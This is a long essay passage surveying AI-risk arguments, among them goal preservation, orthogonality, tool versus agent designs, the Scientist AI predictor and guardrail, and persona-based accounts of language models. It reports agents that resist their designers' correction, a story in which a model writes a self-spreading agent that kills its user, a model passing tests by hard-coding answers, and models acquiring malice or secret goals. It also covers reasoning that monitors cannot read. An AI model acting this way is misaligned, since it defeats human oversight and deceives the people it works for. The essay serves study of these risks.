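Goal integrity has exceptions. In one of Häggström's stories, a stronger AI that cares about ecosystems captures the paperclip machine and reads its source code. The captor threatens to destroy the machine and every paperclip it finds unless the machine rewrites its goal. If the machine complies, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips. The machine ends up with a better goal, but it agrees to the change only because it calculates that this will produce the most paperclips.

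### When an agent keeps its goal

Mathematically, goal integrity is rational only under certain conditions. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues studied an agent that at every step chooses both an action and its goal for the next step. Each goal is a *utility function*, a rule that gives every situation a score between 0 and 1. The agent adds up the scores it expects in future, giving later ones less weight.

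Their example is a general-purpose AI that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its goal with one that scores every situation as 1. Whether it uses the command depends on how it evaluates the future, which some invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the step before, so a constant score of 1 adds up to 10. Suppose also that, by its original goal, the agent averages 0.6 per step while trying to win and would average only 0.1 after replacing that goal.

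| How the agent evaluates the change | Value of keeping the goal | Value of replacing it | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the goal it will have afterwards | 6 | 10 | Replaces it |
| By its present goal, without foreseeing that it will play differently | 6 | 6 | Either |
| By its present goal, foreseeing that it will play worse | 6 | 1 | Keeps it |

Everitt and colleagues call the first agent hedonistic, the second ignorant and the third realistic. They proved that the hedonistic agent does best, by its own measure, if it gives itself the easy goal. The ignorant agent is indifferent and may damage itself by accident, while the realistic agent makes only harmless changes. They note that the realistic agent's success by its original goal is nearly a tautology, because it is defined to maximise that goal.

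So Häggström's mechanism works for an agent that foresees what a change would do and judges it by its current goal, but it doesn't follow from intelligence alone. This leaves room for Müller and Cannon's objection but gives it little support, since the hedonistic agent does change its goal and ends up with nothing resembling an ethic. Everitt and colleagues warn that in the worst case it would care only about surviving to enjoy its perfect scores. The mechanism that would keep a good goal from drifting would also preserve a bad one, and they point out that a realistic agent with the wrong goal would resist its designers' attempts to correct it.

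*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by the philosophers Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues more directly against goal integrity. Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means to its current goals. Suppose a machine gives up its paperclip goal on Monday and makes no paperclips on Tuesday. It hadn't yet failed at the goal when it gave it up, and by Tuesday it no longer wanted paperclips. They argue that dropping the goal was therefore not irrational at any point.

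A critic responded with a version of one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days, and she knows she will lose interest overnight unless she presses a button that preserves her goal. The critic thinks her mistake is deciding not to press it, because at that moment she still wants a blue wall and can see that there won't be one. The paper anticipates this objection and answers that the failure comes only once she no longer has the goal. Southan told another reader that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it, and that the argument is only that instrumental rationality doesn't forbid dropping it.

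Who is right seems to depend on what having a goal involves. If Marian cares about how the wall ends up, the critic has the stronger argument. If her goal is more like a hobby, which she pursues only while it interests her, she has no reason to guard it. Engineers might build machines with the second kind of goal, but companies have a reason to prefer the first kind because they want agents that will finish long jobs. Southan accepted in the same discussion that there could be other reasons to expect an AI to keep its goals.

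### Considering a thought and accepting it

Häggström answers the question about the Go program's thoughts, which goal integrity leaves open, by distinguishing two meanings of "accessible". A thought is *weakly* accessible to a machine if the machine can consider whether it is true, and *strongly* accessible if the machine can also come to believe it. Every thought on Müller and Cannon's list must be weakly accessible to a superintelligent Go program, because they are all accessible to us, and people who warn about AI don't need to deny this.

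Strong accessibility is different, because becoming more intelligent can make a thought *less* strongly accessible. For example, a more intelligent machine will find it harder to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. So if the Go program never accepts that killing all humans is, other things being equal, bad, the reason could be that the statement is false as the program understands it. For a machine that values only winning at Go, "bad" means "leading to fewer wins". If killing everyone wouldn't affect the number of wins, it is neither good nor bad by that measure.

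This answers the charge that the line between the two lists is arbitrary. The first four thoughts are predictions about what would help the program win, which it can check against its model of the world. Most of the ten are judgements about what is worth having, and they would guide the program only if it accepted a standard other than winning.

Leonard Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, makes the point without the peculiar definition of "bad". The orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from final goals but not from moral reasoning, so a superintelligence might write the best ethics papers ever written and have no interest in acting on them. Müller and Cannon had objected that the thesis denies any link between intelligence and the ability to reflect on goals, but on Dung's reading it allows for one.

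### If there are moral truths

Häggström's explanation of "bad" assumes that the word can only mean bad by the agent's own standard. Many philosophers would reject that because they are *moral realists*, who think some things are good or bad whatever anyone wants. Häggström concedes that realism could undo much of the reply. In particular, the answer to Lindenfors assumed that such a mind could have a fixed final goal, like making paperclips. That was part of what was in dispute, and Häggström admits to "a bit of circularity" there.

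Moral realism alone wouldn't be enough to support the objection. A paperclip machine might learn that morality consists of the Ten Commandments and carry on as before, because its goal is to make paperclips. The objection also requires that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover the objective moral facts, and that any such agent who knows them will act on them. Häggström calls the combination of realism and these two conditions the Moral Realism Tall Order. He is sceptical of it, but accepts that it would defeat most of the argument for goal integrity if it held.

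Dung cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers on these views. About 65% of those who specialise in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards realism. About 41% accepted or leaned towards *internalism*, the view that sincerely judging an action to be right necessarily brings some motivation to do it, while 45% favoured the opposite view, externalism. If the two opinions were independent, around 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, which would make the real share lower. Many internalists hold only a weaker view, on which the motivation appears in people who are psychologically normal or fully rational, and other desires can override it.

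Dung argues that even the strong view may not help, because it is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. Philosophers use the term *amoralists* for people who understand morality in theory but are unmoved by it. A strong internalist accepts that a professor of ethics could be like this, but says that such a professor isn't making a genuine moral judgement when calling stealing wrong. In the same way, if a superintelligence agreed that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, the internalist would conclude that it hadn't sincerely judged killing to be wrong, which Dung says "is not comforting".

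Müller and Cannon could respond that a machine incapable of genuine moral judgement doesn't surpass us in *every* domain, so it isn't a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition. They may be right, but a machine that surpassed us in every other domain would still be dangerous, even if it didn't meet that definition.

Externalism, the opposite view, denies only that making a moral judgement guarantees the motivation to act on it. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) observes that an externalist can still believe that an AI might commit itself to acting on its moral judgements. Whether a particular machine has that motivation would then depend on how people built and trained it.

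A machine that questioned its goals could also reach conclusions that endanger humans. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, there is a "decent chance" that humans and AI would come to agree about them. But a genuine moral agent would follow objective values whether or not its designers liked them. Bostrom considered the possibility that the true morality is to maximise pleasure. A machine convinced of this would have strong moral reasons to convert all the matter it could reach into whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are far from the best arrangement, so it would kill us. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which the machine gets almost the whole accessible universe and leaves us the Milky Way.

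Müller and Cannon acknowledge that a superintelligence might conclude that human extinction was for the best. They say this would undermine the spirit of talking about "risk". But the people who would be killed could still reasonably call it a risk.

They consider one more way to rescue the argument, which is to claim that any goal is as good as any other, so reflecting on goals would reveal nothing. Orthogonality would then hold for general intelligence as well. But they think that anyone who held this view could call extinction bad only "in my ethics" and could not argue with someone who welcomed it. Häggström, who doubts moral realism but argues about ethics almost daily, calls that a straw man.

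Nobody knows whether the Tall Order holds, so Häggström treats it as one more uncertainty, which lowers the probability of catastrophe but not to zero. In 2021 he estimated that probability at around 10% over the next hundred years.

### Are people evidence that reason can change goals?

Müller and Cannon's best evidence is that people do change their goals. Häggström suggests this may be a symptom of confusion. We are unsure what our final goals are, or even whether we have any, so we try different ways of living until one suits us, and other people can influence us fairly easily. A machine whose final goal was to make paperclips would not have this confusion. Häggström thinks the nearest human equivalent to its dedication is an addict who robs his mother to pay for heroin.

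Dung proposes that our final goals could be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody reasons their way out of. The ambitions we do revise would then be means to these deeper goals. This explanation is a little too convenient, because a defender can always claim that a goal someone gave up wasn't really final. The same complaint applies to Häggström's answer to Lindenfors. If no observation could count as a change of final goal, we can't use the claim that final goals are stable to predict how people or machines will behave.

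But the human evidence doesn't support Müller and Cannon's argument. A woman brought up to make paperclips would also get hungry, bored and fond of people. If she gave up paperclips after thinking it over, those other desires would have played a part. Her case would be good evidence that a creature with many competing desires can use reason to rearrange them, but not that reason could lead a creature with only one desire to give it up. Careful thought has also led people to different conclusions, with some choosing vegetarianism and others holy war.

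The same observation also weakens the argument from goal integrity, which is most convincing for a machine with a single goal that it can state exactly. Nobody has built a broadly capable machine like that. If real systems have several conflicting tendencies, reflection might well change which of them wins. Stuart Armstrong suggested to Häggström that one could think of a machine's goal as moving through a space of possible goals until it settles. It could settle almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, but only on the true morality if the Tall Order is right. An intermediate possibility is that there are a handful of places where it could settle, and the task would then be to start the machine where reflection would lead it to a goal we could live with. Asking where a particular kind of system would end up seems better than asking whether reason can change goals.

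Some philosophers expect learning itself to make machines more moral. Dung discusses Peter Railton's 2020 proposal that learning to respond to the morally relevant features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features may depend on each other. Railton cited evidence such as the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If he is right, developers might be unable to remove the first ability without damaging the second. Dung's own summary of *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* adds computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few of the great scientists and intellectuals of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and calls the paperclip story "highly unrealistic", arguing that it assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values.

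Dung's distinction between moral reasoning and moral motivation doesn't fully answer Railton's claim, which is about how minds develop. If that claim held for machines, it would be a real reason for optimism, but the evidence for it comes from humans, who share social instincts before they learn anything. A very capable system could be dangerous even if intelligence and values are not completely separate, as long as some of the goals it could have would be bad for us.

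Dung says that undermining the orthogonality thesis would require showing that a system can't acquire certain abilities unless it has certain goals. Current practice gives some reason to doubt that abilities depend on goals in this way. Developers can use reinforcement learning to make a system excellent at maximising more or less any reward, including a pointless one, and some game-playing systems have learned to circle endlessly, collecting points. Dung assumes that the reward determines the system's final goal, which is questionable, because training may leave a system pursuing some by-product of the reward instead. Dung also leaves open whether a system could learn to handle a wide range of complicated real-world tasks from just any reward. If it couldn't, having broad abilities would somewhat limit which goals a system could have.

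Despite their objection, Müller and Cannon accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do "significant damage, if designed or used badly", perhaps on a catastrophic scale. They add that they "could well be wrong" about the larger argument, and that it deserves investigation because so much is at stake. They deny that the damage would come from a superintelligence beyond human control, and they think this makes the problem of controlling AI very different. That would follow if instrumental systems had to stay within frames set by people. But a system that could consider its own off switch without ever asking whether its goal was good would fit both their description of instrumental AI and Häggström's description of the threat.

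## The proposal to build general capability without an agent

Several researchers accept that a highly capable machine with the wrong goal would be dangerous, and propose building highly capable machines with no goals of their own. MIRI thinks a superintelligence would very likely behave as though it had goals. These researchers think its behavior depends on how people build it, and that people could get most of what they want from AI without building an agent.

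### A tool that recommends and stops

Holden Karnofsky put forward the best-known early version of this proposal in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), his review of the institute, now MIRI, for the charity evaluator GiveWell. He modelled it on Google Maps, which compares possible routes, scores them on distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. Nothing in the program is aimed at getting her to take the route, so tricking her would serve no purpose.

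Karnofsky thought a program of any intelligence could take in a fixed set of data and a quantity to maximise, such as the number of patients cured, and calculate which action would score highest. An agent would then carry out that action, while a tool would explain the calculation to its user, including what the action would probably lead to and which alternatives also scored well. The Lisbon program would be a tool if it only listed the flights. Programmers can usually write the calculation separately from whatever follows it, so they could leave out the instruction to act.

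Earlier writers had also imagined machines that only answer questions, called oracles, but they tended to picture them as confined agents. Karnofsky's tool doesn't need to be confined, because it isn't trying to escape. He called it a "category error" to describe such a program as wanting anything.

The proposal appealed partly because people could test a tool's ideas before using them. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster from an all-powerful agent above 90%, even if experts were convinced they had proved its goals were good. He reasoned that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them. A tool could help people examine a proposed goal before giving it to any agent.

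Karnofsky also answered some objections. A tool that needed more data could explain what to collect and why. It could help design a better version of itself, and the process could stop after a set number of rounds, leaving another tool. Some people might still build agents to gain power over their rivals. Karnofsky replied that people that reckless wouldn't bother with a theory of safe goals either, so the remedy was security measures to stop them.

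The explanation is harder to get right than the Google Maps example suggests. A plan to reorganise a health service is too long to show on a screen the way a route can be, so the program has to choose what to mention. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* repeats Stuart Armstrong's warning that the summary might omit the drawback people care about most, or present the plan as attractively as possible. That could happen without any intention to deceive, for example if developers had rewarded summaries that users liked.

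### Many services instead of one mind

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposes a different way to get general capability. Developers build AI systems to perform tasks, and a collection of such systems could eventually cover every task people want done, including developing new systems. Drexler calls this *comprehensive AI services*. Each service does a job with limited scope and resources, then returns a result. If people wanted to design a hospital, for instance, some services might draft plans while others checked the structure and estimated the cost, and people would choose among the results. AI research is also made up of tasks, so services could speed up AI progress enormously without any single machine rewriting itself.

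Translation is one of Drexler's examples of a service that could be both superhuman and safe. A translator needs wide knowledge, since translating a medical report is hard without knowing some medicine, but its job is still to turn one text into another. A chess engine is harmless partly because it can't represent its own off switch. A superhuman translator might know a lot about off switches, but Drexler claims it would still have no use for that knowledge.

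To keep the services from steering the world, developers would limit the information and resources each one gets, people would guide the work, and competing systems would check one another. Drexler also argues that optimising a system hard for a bounded task constrains it, contrary to the usual worry about strong optimisation.

The proposal's discussion of advice is its most useful part for judging tools. If developers score a financial adviser by how rich its clients become, it can improve its score by manipulating them into following its plans. Scoring it only on how well a plan would work *if* the client adopted it removes that incentive. Drexler admits that competition might still favour systems whose messages are perversely appealing.

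Drexler thinks that people who worry about superintelligent agents are themselves treating machines as human. He argues that their picture of a rational agent began as an idealised model of a human decision maker, and that they assume anything intelligent must fill the role of a mind. He also uses the orthogonality thesis against their view, since it implies that even very high intelligence can serve small, bounded goals.

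The proposal is weakest for the broadest jobs. A service that plans a company's strategy or runs a long research programme might need most of the abilities that people fear in an agent, and developers would then have to find out whether it pursued goals of its own. Drexler grants that services could help people build dangerous agents, and that more study is needed on how to keep agent-like behaviour from emerging. In a later essay, he recommends "open agencies", in which AI systems plan and carry out the work under human guidance, and no single opaque agent does everything.

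### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose *Scientist AI*, the most detailed attempt to design a general system that isn't an agent. They say dangerous agency requires intelligence, the ability to act on the world, and a preference for some outcomes over others. They would keep the intelligence, restrict the system's actions to reporting probabilities, and remove the preferences.

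The user supplies a question and a possible answer, and the system returns the probability that the answer is right. A *world model* generates theories that would explain the available data. Each theory gets more weight if it fits the data well, and less if it takes more bits to state, much as Legg and Hutter gave more weight to simpler environments. An *inference machine* then takes the weighted average of the theories' predictions. Suppose two theories about a new drug have equal weight, and one predicts that it will harm 40% of patients while the other predicts no harm. The system should report a 20% risk. A network trained in the ordinary way might converge on the theory that predicts no harm and report almost no risk. Since nobody can work through every possible theory, the real system would use neural networks to approximate the average.

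*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how to train such a system. Developers would first rewrite most of the training text as records of who said what. "Hello!" would become a record that a certain person said "Hello!", and a claim about the economy would become a record that somebody made that claim. The system would then have to estimate whether the claim was true, as one possible explanation of why the person made it. This training is meant to make the system explain human goals and lies rather than copy them.

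The developers would also never reward the system for the effects of its answers. Suppose it forecasts that a candidate will win an election, and the forecast persuades people to vote for her. If developers kept the versions whose forecasts came true, they might select one that influences elections. To avoid this, Bengio and colleagues would train the system only on a fixed set of data. The election result could go into the data for a later system, but nobody would use it to choose between versions of the current one. They call this *consequence invariance*. Users could also ask for a forecast of what would happen if the system didn't exist.

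Ordinary program code that people can inspect would direct the system whenever it needed to search or use other software. A *guardrail* would estimate the harm each answer might cause and withhold the answer if the risk was too high.

The 2026 paper also offers a mathematical argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor by accident. "Dangerous" here means that the predictor would raise the risk of some serious harm above a set threshold even with the guardrail in place. The main result is:

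probability of getting a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

All possible predictors can be grouped by how well they score in training. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, before training has favoured some predictors over others. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If one in a billion predictors in every group were dangerous, and training could make dangerous predictors at most a thousand times more common, the chance of getting one would be at most one in a million.

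These numbers are only an illustration, and the bound is reassuring only if C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be small because a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, which is unlikely to happen by chance. They expect C to be small because training never rewards harmful effects. Both expectations are reasonable, but researchers still have to test whether they hold for neural networks. A network might contain an optimiser that nobody intended, and Bengio and colleagues concede that a system could hold some beliefs that it can't put into words for people to check.

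LawZero, the non-profit where Bengio is scientific director, notes in its announcement *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that the argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes, or larger agents that people build around the predictor. The 2025 paper warned that someone could build such an agent by running the predictor in a loop, as programmers do with language models, and asking it at each step what an agent with a certain goal would do.

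### When the answer is the dangerous part

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, a story posted on LessWrong, argues that even a system with no goals could produce something catastrophic by answering a question well. The language model in the story has no desires, no memory between questions and no information about which machine it is running on. A user asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests two online shops. When the user asks for a better way, the model writes a short program that prompts the model for a list of ideas, prompts it to write code for each idea, and runs the code.

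In one ending, the user reads the program and decides not to run it. In the other, the user runs it, and some of the copies detect that they are badly coordinated and write programs to fix that. They spread across the other computers they can reach, and one group shuts down the rest. The result is a self-improving system that kills the user in pursuit of paperclips. The model wrote an agent because an agent was a good answer, not because it was pursuing any of these outcomes.

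*Tools want to become agents* makes a similar argument about AI planning tools. A good plan uses the most effective resources available to the user, and one of these is the tool itself, so the tool may recommend that the user let it act.

The ending in which nothing happens is good evidence for Karnofsky's view. A user can easily decline to run a program when nothing is trying to persuade them, but declining might be much harder if an agent wanted the program to run. A tool's safety therefore depends on users understanding what it gives them and on every one of them being careful. The guardrail in the Scientist AI design would help by assessing what releasing the program might do, but it would have to detect the danger in a few lines of code.

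Some plans are dangerous as soon as anyone has them. MegaSyn's list of poisons was one, and it didn't involve an agent. But a fixed set of instructions for taking over the world would probably fail as soon as something unexpected happened. To overcome resistance, the plan would need a person or an agent to notice obstacles and adapt. The story therefore supports the loss-of-control claim only if the answer includes an agent and somebody switches it on. A commenter on *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* objected to separating agency from optimisation power, arguing that the two are clearly related on any reasonable definition. That seems right for plans that have to survive opposition, but less so for tasks such as predicting protein shapes.

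Tools could also make later agents more dangerous. *LLMs as a planning overhang* raises the concern that people will build very good planning tools, which the first influential agents could then use immediately. It also discusses speeding up work on agents so that they arrive before the tools become too powerful, which is nearly the opposite of what Karnofsky recommended.

### Why tools turn into agents

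Even if tools are safer, people may not be content with them. Gwern points out that people who ask Google Maps for directions really want to be at their destination without having to drive. A person who approves every step also limits how fast a system can work. If approval takes half the time of each trade, even an infinitely fast trading program can only double the overall speed. As the program gets faster, approval accounts for more of the remaining delay, so a company gains more by removing the person.

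People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where humans play with computer help, strong players at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the computer to catch blunders. By about 2007, according to Gwern, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

Gwern's more original claim is that agents will be better at thinking as well as acting. A system learns faster if it can choose which data to study, how long to work on a problem and what experiment to run next. For example, a medical trial that adjusts to its early results can often reach a conclusion with far fewer patients than a fixed one. Gwern also offers a simple proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to only answer questions.

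The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful, and it doesn't show how large the advantage would be. A system can also choose experiments without caring what happens outside the laboratory. Bengio and colleagues describe ways to choose informative experiments using probabilities alone, and the 2026 design would let visible program code make such choices. Gwern's examples show that a system benefits from directing its own learning, but they don't show that it needs goals for the world at large.

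Yudkowsky and Soares expect training for success to produce persistence as well, so they think developers will find it hard to keep that distinction. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on their book's website, they cite Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected answers instead of solving the general problem. Neither Anthropic nor its users wanted that, but training had rewarded passing the tests.

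This is a strong argument against turning a model trained by reinforcement learning into a tool just by telling it to give advice. It applies less directly to Scientist AI, which developers would never reward for getting things done. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that a system without such training won't be able to solve the hardest problems. Bengio's group thinks such a system could solve them. To judge whether a theorem is true, for instance, it would generate possible outlines of a proof, estimate whether each step holds, and use the results to improve its answer. Nobody has shown whether this would work as well on long, difficult problems as training a model to succeed at them.

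### What companies have built since

Karnofsky thought in 2012 that tools "ought to be our default picture" of how general AI would work, because almost all software could run that way. Companies have since put much of their effort into agents. In January 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year, and Google and Microsoft promoted agents at their conferences. In January 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, asked readers of the newsletter *Import AI 441* (Clark, 2026), "My agents are working. Are yours?" He expected agents to become a regular part of life on the internet, alongside people and the programs that collect data from websites. The models that broke into the AI Security Institute's simulated network later that year were acting as agents, and so was the AI that ran the shop in San Francisco.

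Gwern and Yudkowsky were therefore right about what developers would choose to build. Drexler's record is mixed. In one chapter of the 2019 report, he wrote that general agents "offer no compelling value", and companies evidently disagree. But many of their agents do limited jobs and then stop, as Drexler's services would. *Orchestrating Intelligence*, from Drexler's newsletter, observes that "agentic" products often consist of one model directing several specialised ones. Such products look more like a collection of services, but a collection that works towards one goal for hours with nobody checking its decisions could pose the same danger as a single agent.

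Companies chose to build agents because customers and investors wanted them, not because they had built a non-agent at the same scale and found it worse. The popularity of agents therefore doesn't show that a general non-agent is impossible or would be less capable. The closest existing system is a language model trained only to predict text. The 2025 paper classifies such a model as not goal-directed, although a user can prompt it to imitate someone who has goals. These models acquire very broad knowledge from a fixed collection of text, which suggests that breadth doesn't require an agent. But a growing share of recent capability gains has come from reinforcement learning, as Gwern's argument would predict.

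Scientist AI is still in development. The 2026 paper lists requirements for the program that would turn ordinary text into records of who said what, but doesn't supply a finished method. LawZero (2026) announced in July that Nvidia had donated computing power to train and test the system's main components at scale. Those tests should begin to show how well the system performs, but it would still have to compete with agents that customers already use.

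The predictor might not have to replace agents. LawZero also wants to use it as a guardrail for companies' agents, blocking any action whose predicted risk of harm was too high. A company could then keep its agents and avoid much of the delay of human approval. But according to the 2025 paper, the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, or the agent could get around it. Non-agents would therefore have to keep pace with the best agents, even if they were used only as guardrails.

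## Whether systems trained on human text are human-like, and whether that makes them safer

Early writers on AI risk imagined minds that engineers would build from scratch and that could have almost any goal. The agents that companies sell in 2026 started out as predictors of human writing. If a system learns to reason by copying people, it may also pick up something like human goals, and the paperclip machine would then be a poor picture of what companies are building.

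### Goals picked up by imitation

Salib and Goldstein (2025), in *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky*, argue that the classic case for AI risk depended on both the orthogonality thesis and the assumption that an AI's final goal is a random draw from all possible goals, very few of which leave room for humans. A model that learns its reasoning from human text doesn't get its goals at random, and Salib and Goldstein expect those goals to be roughly human too.

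In one version of the paperclip story, someone asks a machine for exactly one million paperclips. The machine makes them but can never be completely certain that it counted correctly, so it turns the solar system into counting equipment. Salib and Goldstein find it hard to imagine a language model doing this. They also point out that language models became excellent reasoners without becoming maximisers of anything, although the classic argument would have led us to expect both together.

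This evidence comes mostly from conversations, where a model can do little except reply. A model that talks sensibly about paperclips might still act differently if given a budget and a month to work. But anyone who expects a language model to end up with a bizarre final goal now has to explain how training would replace the ordinary goals it began by copying.

Goldstein had earlier made a related argument with the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini about *language agents*, which store their goals, plans and memories as ordinary sentences and use a language model to decide what to do next. If the Lisbon program were a language agent, its files would contain a line saying that its owner must reach Lisbon by Friday. People could set that goal by writing it down. They could also read the program's notes to explain why it booked a ferry, much as we explain a person's behaviour by what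 she believes and wants. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini thought this made language agents safer than agents whose goals are hidden in numbers tuned by reinforcement learning.

The argument works only if a system makes its decisions in the sentences it writes, and that is becoming less certain. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. An agent's notes might record its instructions perfectly but omit the reasons for its actions.

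### The assistant as a character

*The Persona Selection Model*, by three Anthropic researchers (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), gives the most developed account of how imitation might shape an AI's character. To predict the next line of a story, a network has to keep track of what the characters believe and want. Pre-training on human text therefore produces a network that can simulate a huge number of characters, or *personas*. Post-training then picks out and refines one of them, the helpful Assistant. On this account, predicting what Claude will do is a bit like predicting what a character in a novel will do. It makes sense to talk about the character's goals even if the network that writes the character has none.

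The account predicts that training a model to give a certain answer will make the Assistant more like the sort of person who would give it. This would explain some experimental results. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code in reply to ordinary programming requests, it began to express a wish to harm people or take over the world. On this account, that happened because a programmer who secretly leaves holes in other people's software is more likely than most to be malicious. When researchers kept the same code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code, the wider malice didn't appear. In another experiment, a model trained to use archaic names for birds also said that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the nineteenth century.

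Marks and colleagues also began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, and let the model finish the sentence. It wrote "making paperclips". The researchers think it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's training rewarded such a goal. More likely, the network had learned that the Assistant is an AI, and supplied the kind of secret that AIs have in stories. If so, the model produced the standard example of an inhuman goal because humans had written about it so often.

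Evidence from inside the networks supports the same conclusion. Researchers can find patterns of internal activity that correspond to particular concepts, and many of the patterns active when a model speaks as the Assistant are also active when it reads about other characters. In GPT-4o, the pattern that most strongly controls the malice learned from bad training data is also active when the model reads quotations from morally dubious characters. Marks and colleagues warn that this evidence may be biased, because patterns left over from human text may be the easiest for researchers to recognise.

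Models also make mistakes that no person would. Some have ranked 9.11 above 9.9 despite handling advanced mathematics well. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that it was, answered "No", and then apologised. Marks and colleagues compare such mistakes to a writer's failure to portray a character convincingly. That is plausible, but it makes their account hard to refute, because almost any inhuman behaviour could count as a poor portrayal of a human-like character.

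### What might lie behind the character

People who distrust a language model's friendly manner often picture the model as a *shoggoth*, a tentacled monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, wearing a smiling mask. In this picture, the network has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant character only while doing so serves those goals. In the opposite picture, the network is like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals of its own.

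Marks and colleagues also describe an intermediate case. If a company trains a model to keep users talking, the network might learn a simple mechanism that switches to whichever persona holds the user's attention. The whole system would then pursue engagement even though none of its personas cared about it.

The behaviour of trained models outside their usual chat format counts against a strong version of the shoggoth view, which holds that the model conceals an agent with plans of its own. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the markings that set off a user's message, it continued the text as though the request were a line in a computer file. A hidden agent would presumably have done something more purposeful.

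Another test was less reassuring. The researchers wrote a message in which a user promises to toss a coin. If it lands heads, the model will solve a puzzle about dice, and if it lands tails, the model will work out how best to poison a city's water. They stopped the message just before the result and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue it. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Before post-training, the same network typically split about evenly across fifty versions of the test. Post-training had evidently carried the Assistant's preference for the harmless task beyond the Assistant character and into the user's words.

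Reinforcement learning is the main reason to expect less human-like systems in future. AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go without any human games to copy, which shows that purposeful behaviour can arise without a persona. Salib and Goldstein note that developers now train reasoning models in a similar way, and that this may make the models more strange again, as the classic argument predicted.

How far it does so depends on whether such training teaches a network new abilities or mostly draws out ones it already has. Marks and colleagues cite mixed evidence. Language models struggled to learn forms of encryption that were rare in their original training text, while small models trained on chess puzzles seemed to acquire skills they had lacked. Developers greatly expanded post-training during 2025, and Marks and colleagues didn't notice their account becoming worse at predicting models' behavior.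 They still think it could become much less useful as post-training grows.

### How human-like do the motives have to be?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), thinks it quite plausible that the inner workings of systems trained on human text are alien, and asks whether this would doom us. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would, because a superintelligence with strange drives could bring about the world it most wanted, which would be worthless to us.

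Carlsmith has some doubts that training will give AI systems strange drives, because a language model learns what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean before anyone trains it to be honest or helpful. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to natural selection, which rewarded our ancestors for spreading their genes and left us with a taste for ice cream. But selection could not make genetic fitness our ancestors' goal, because they had no concept of it. Carlsmith also complains that worried observers treat each bizarre chatbot response as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't treat the many cases of good behaviour in unfamiliar situations as evidence that it is easy.

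The larger disagreement is about which motives matter. Yudkowsky calls an AI *sovereign* if we could safely let it optimise the whole future without ever correcting it. Its goals would have to be exactly right, because pushing a slightly wrong goal to its limit might leave nothing we value. A *corrigible* AI, in Carlsmith's sense, has imperfect values but follows instructions and doesn't resist when people correct it or shut it down. It needs motives that rule out certain actions, whatever those actions would achieve. For example, someone committed to honesty in this way won't lie now, even to prevent herself from telling five lies next week.

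Carlsmith thinks such motives can be slightly wrong without causing disaster. He imagines two AIs, one that cares about honesty and one that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some odd cases. The second AI is dangerous only if the two concepts differ in a situation where a lie would help it gain power. People's ideas of honesty also differ in unusual cases, and we don't conclude that only one person can be trusted.

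Carlsmith compares this to sorting photographs. Image classifiers make mistakes on doctored pictures that wouldn't fool a person, so they evidently don't recognise cats as we do, but they still do well on ordinary photographs they have never seen. Producing the *most* cat-like image possible would be harder, because the search would lead to images where the machine's concept of a cat was wrong. Carlsmith thinks turning down a chance to seize power is more like recognising a cat than like producing the most cat-like image.

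He acknowledges that the comparison has a gap. Unlike a cat classifier, a scheming AI might be trying to mislead people about how it will handle the next input. An AI with a long-term goal would also tend to find any route to that goal that its scruples didn't rule out, such as a way to take over without technically lying. Both problems are harder to foresee if the AI's concepts are alien.

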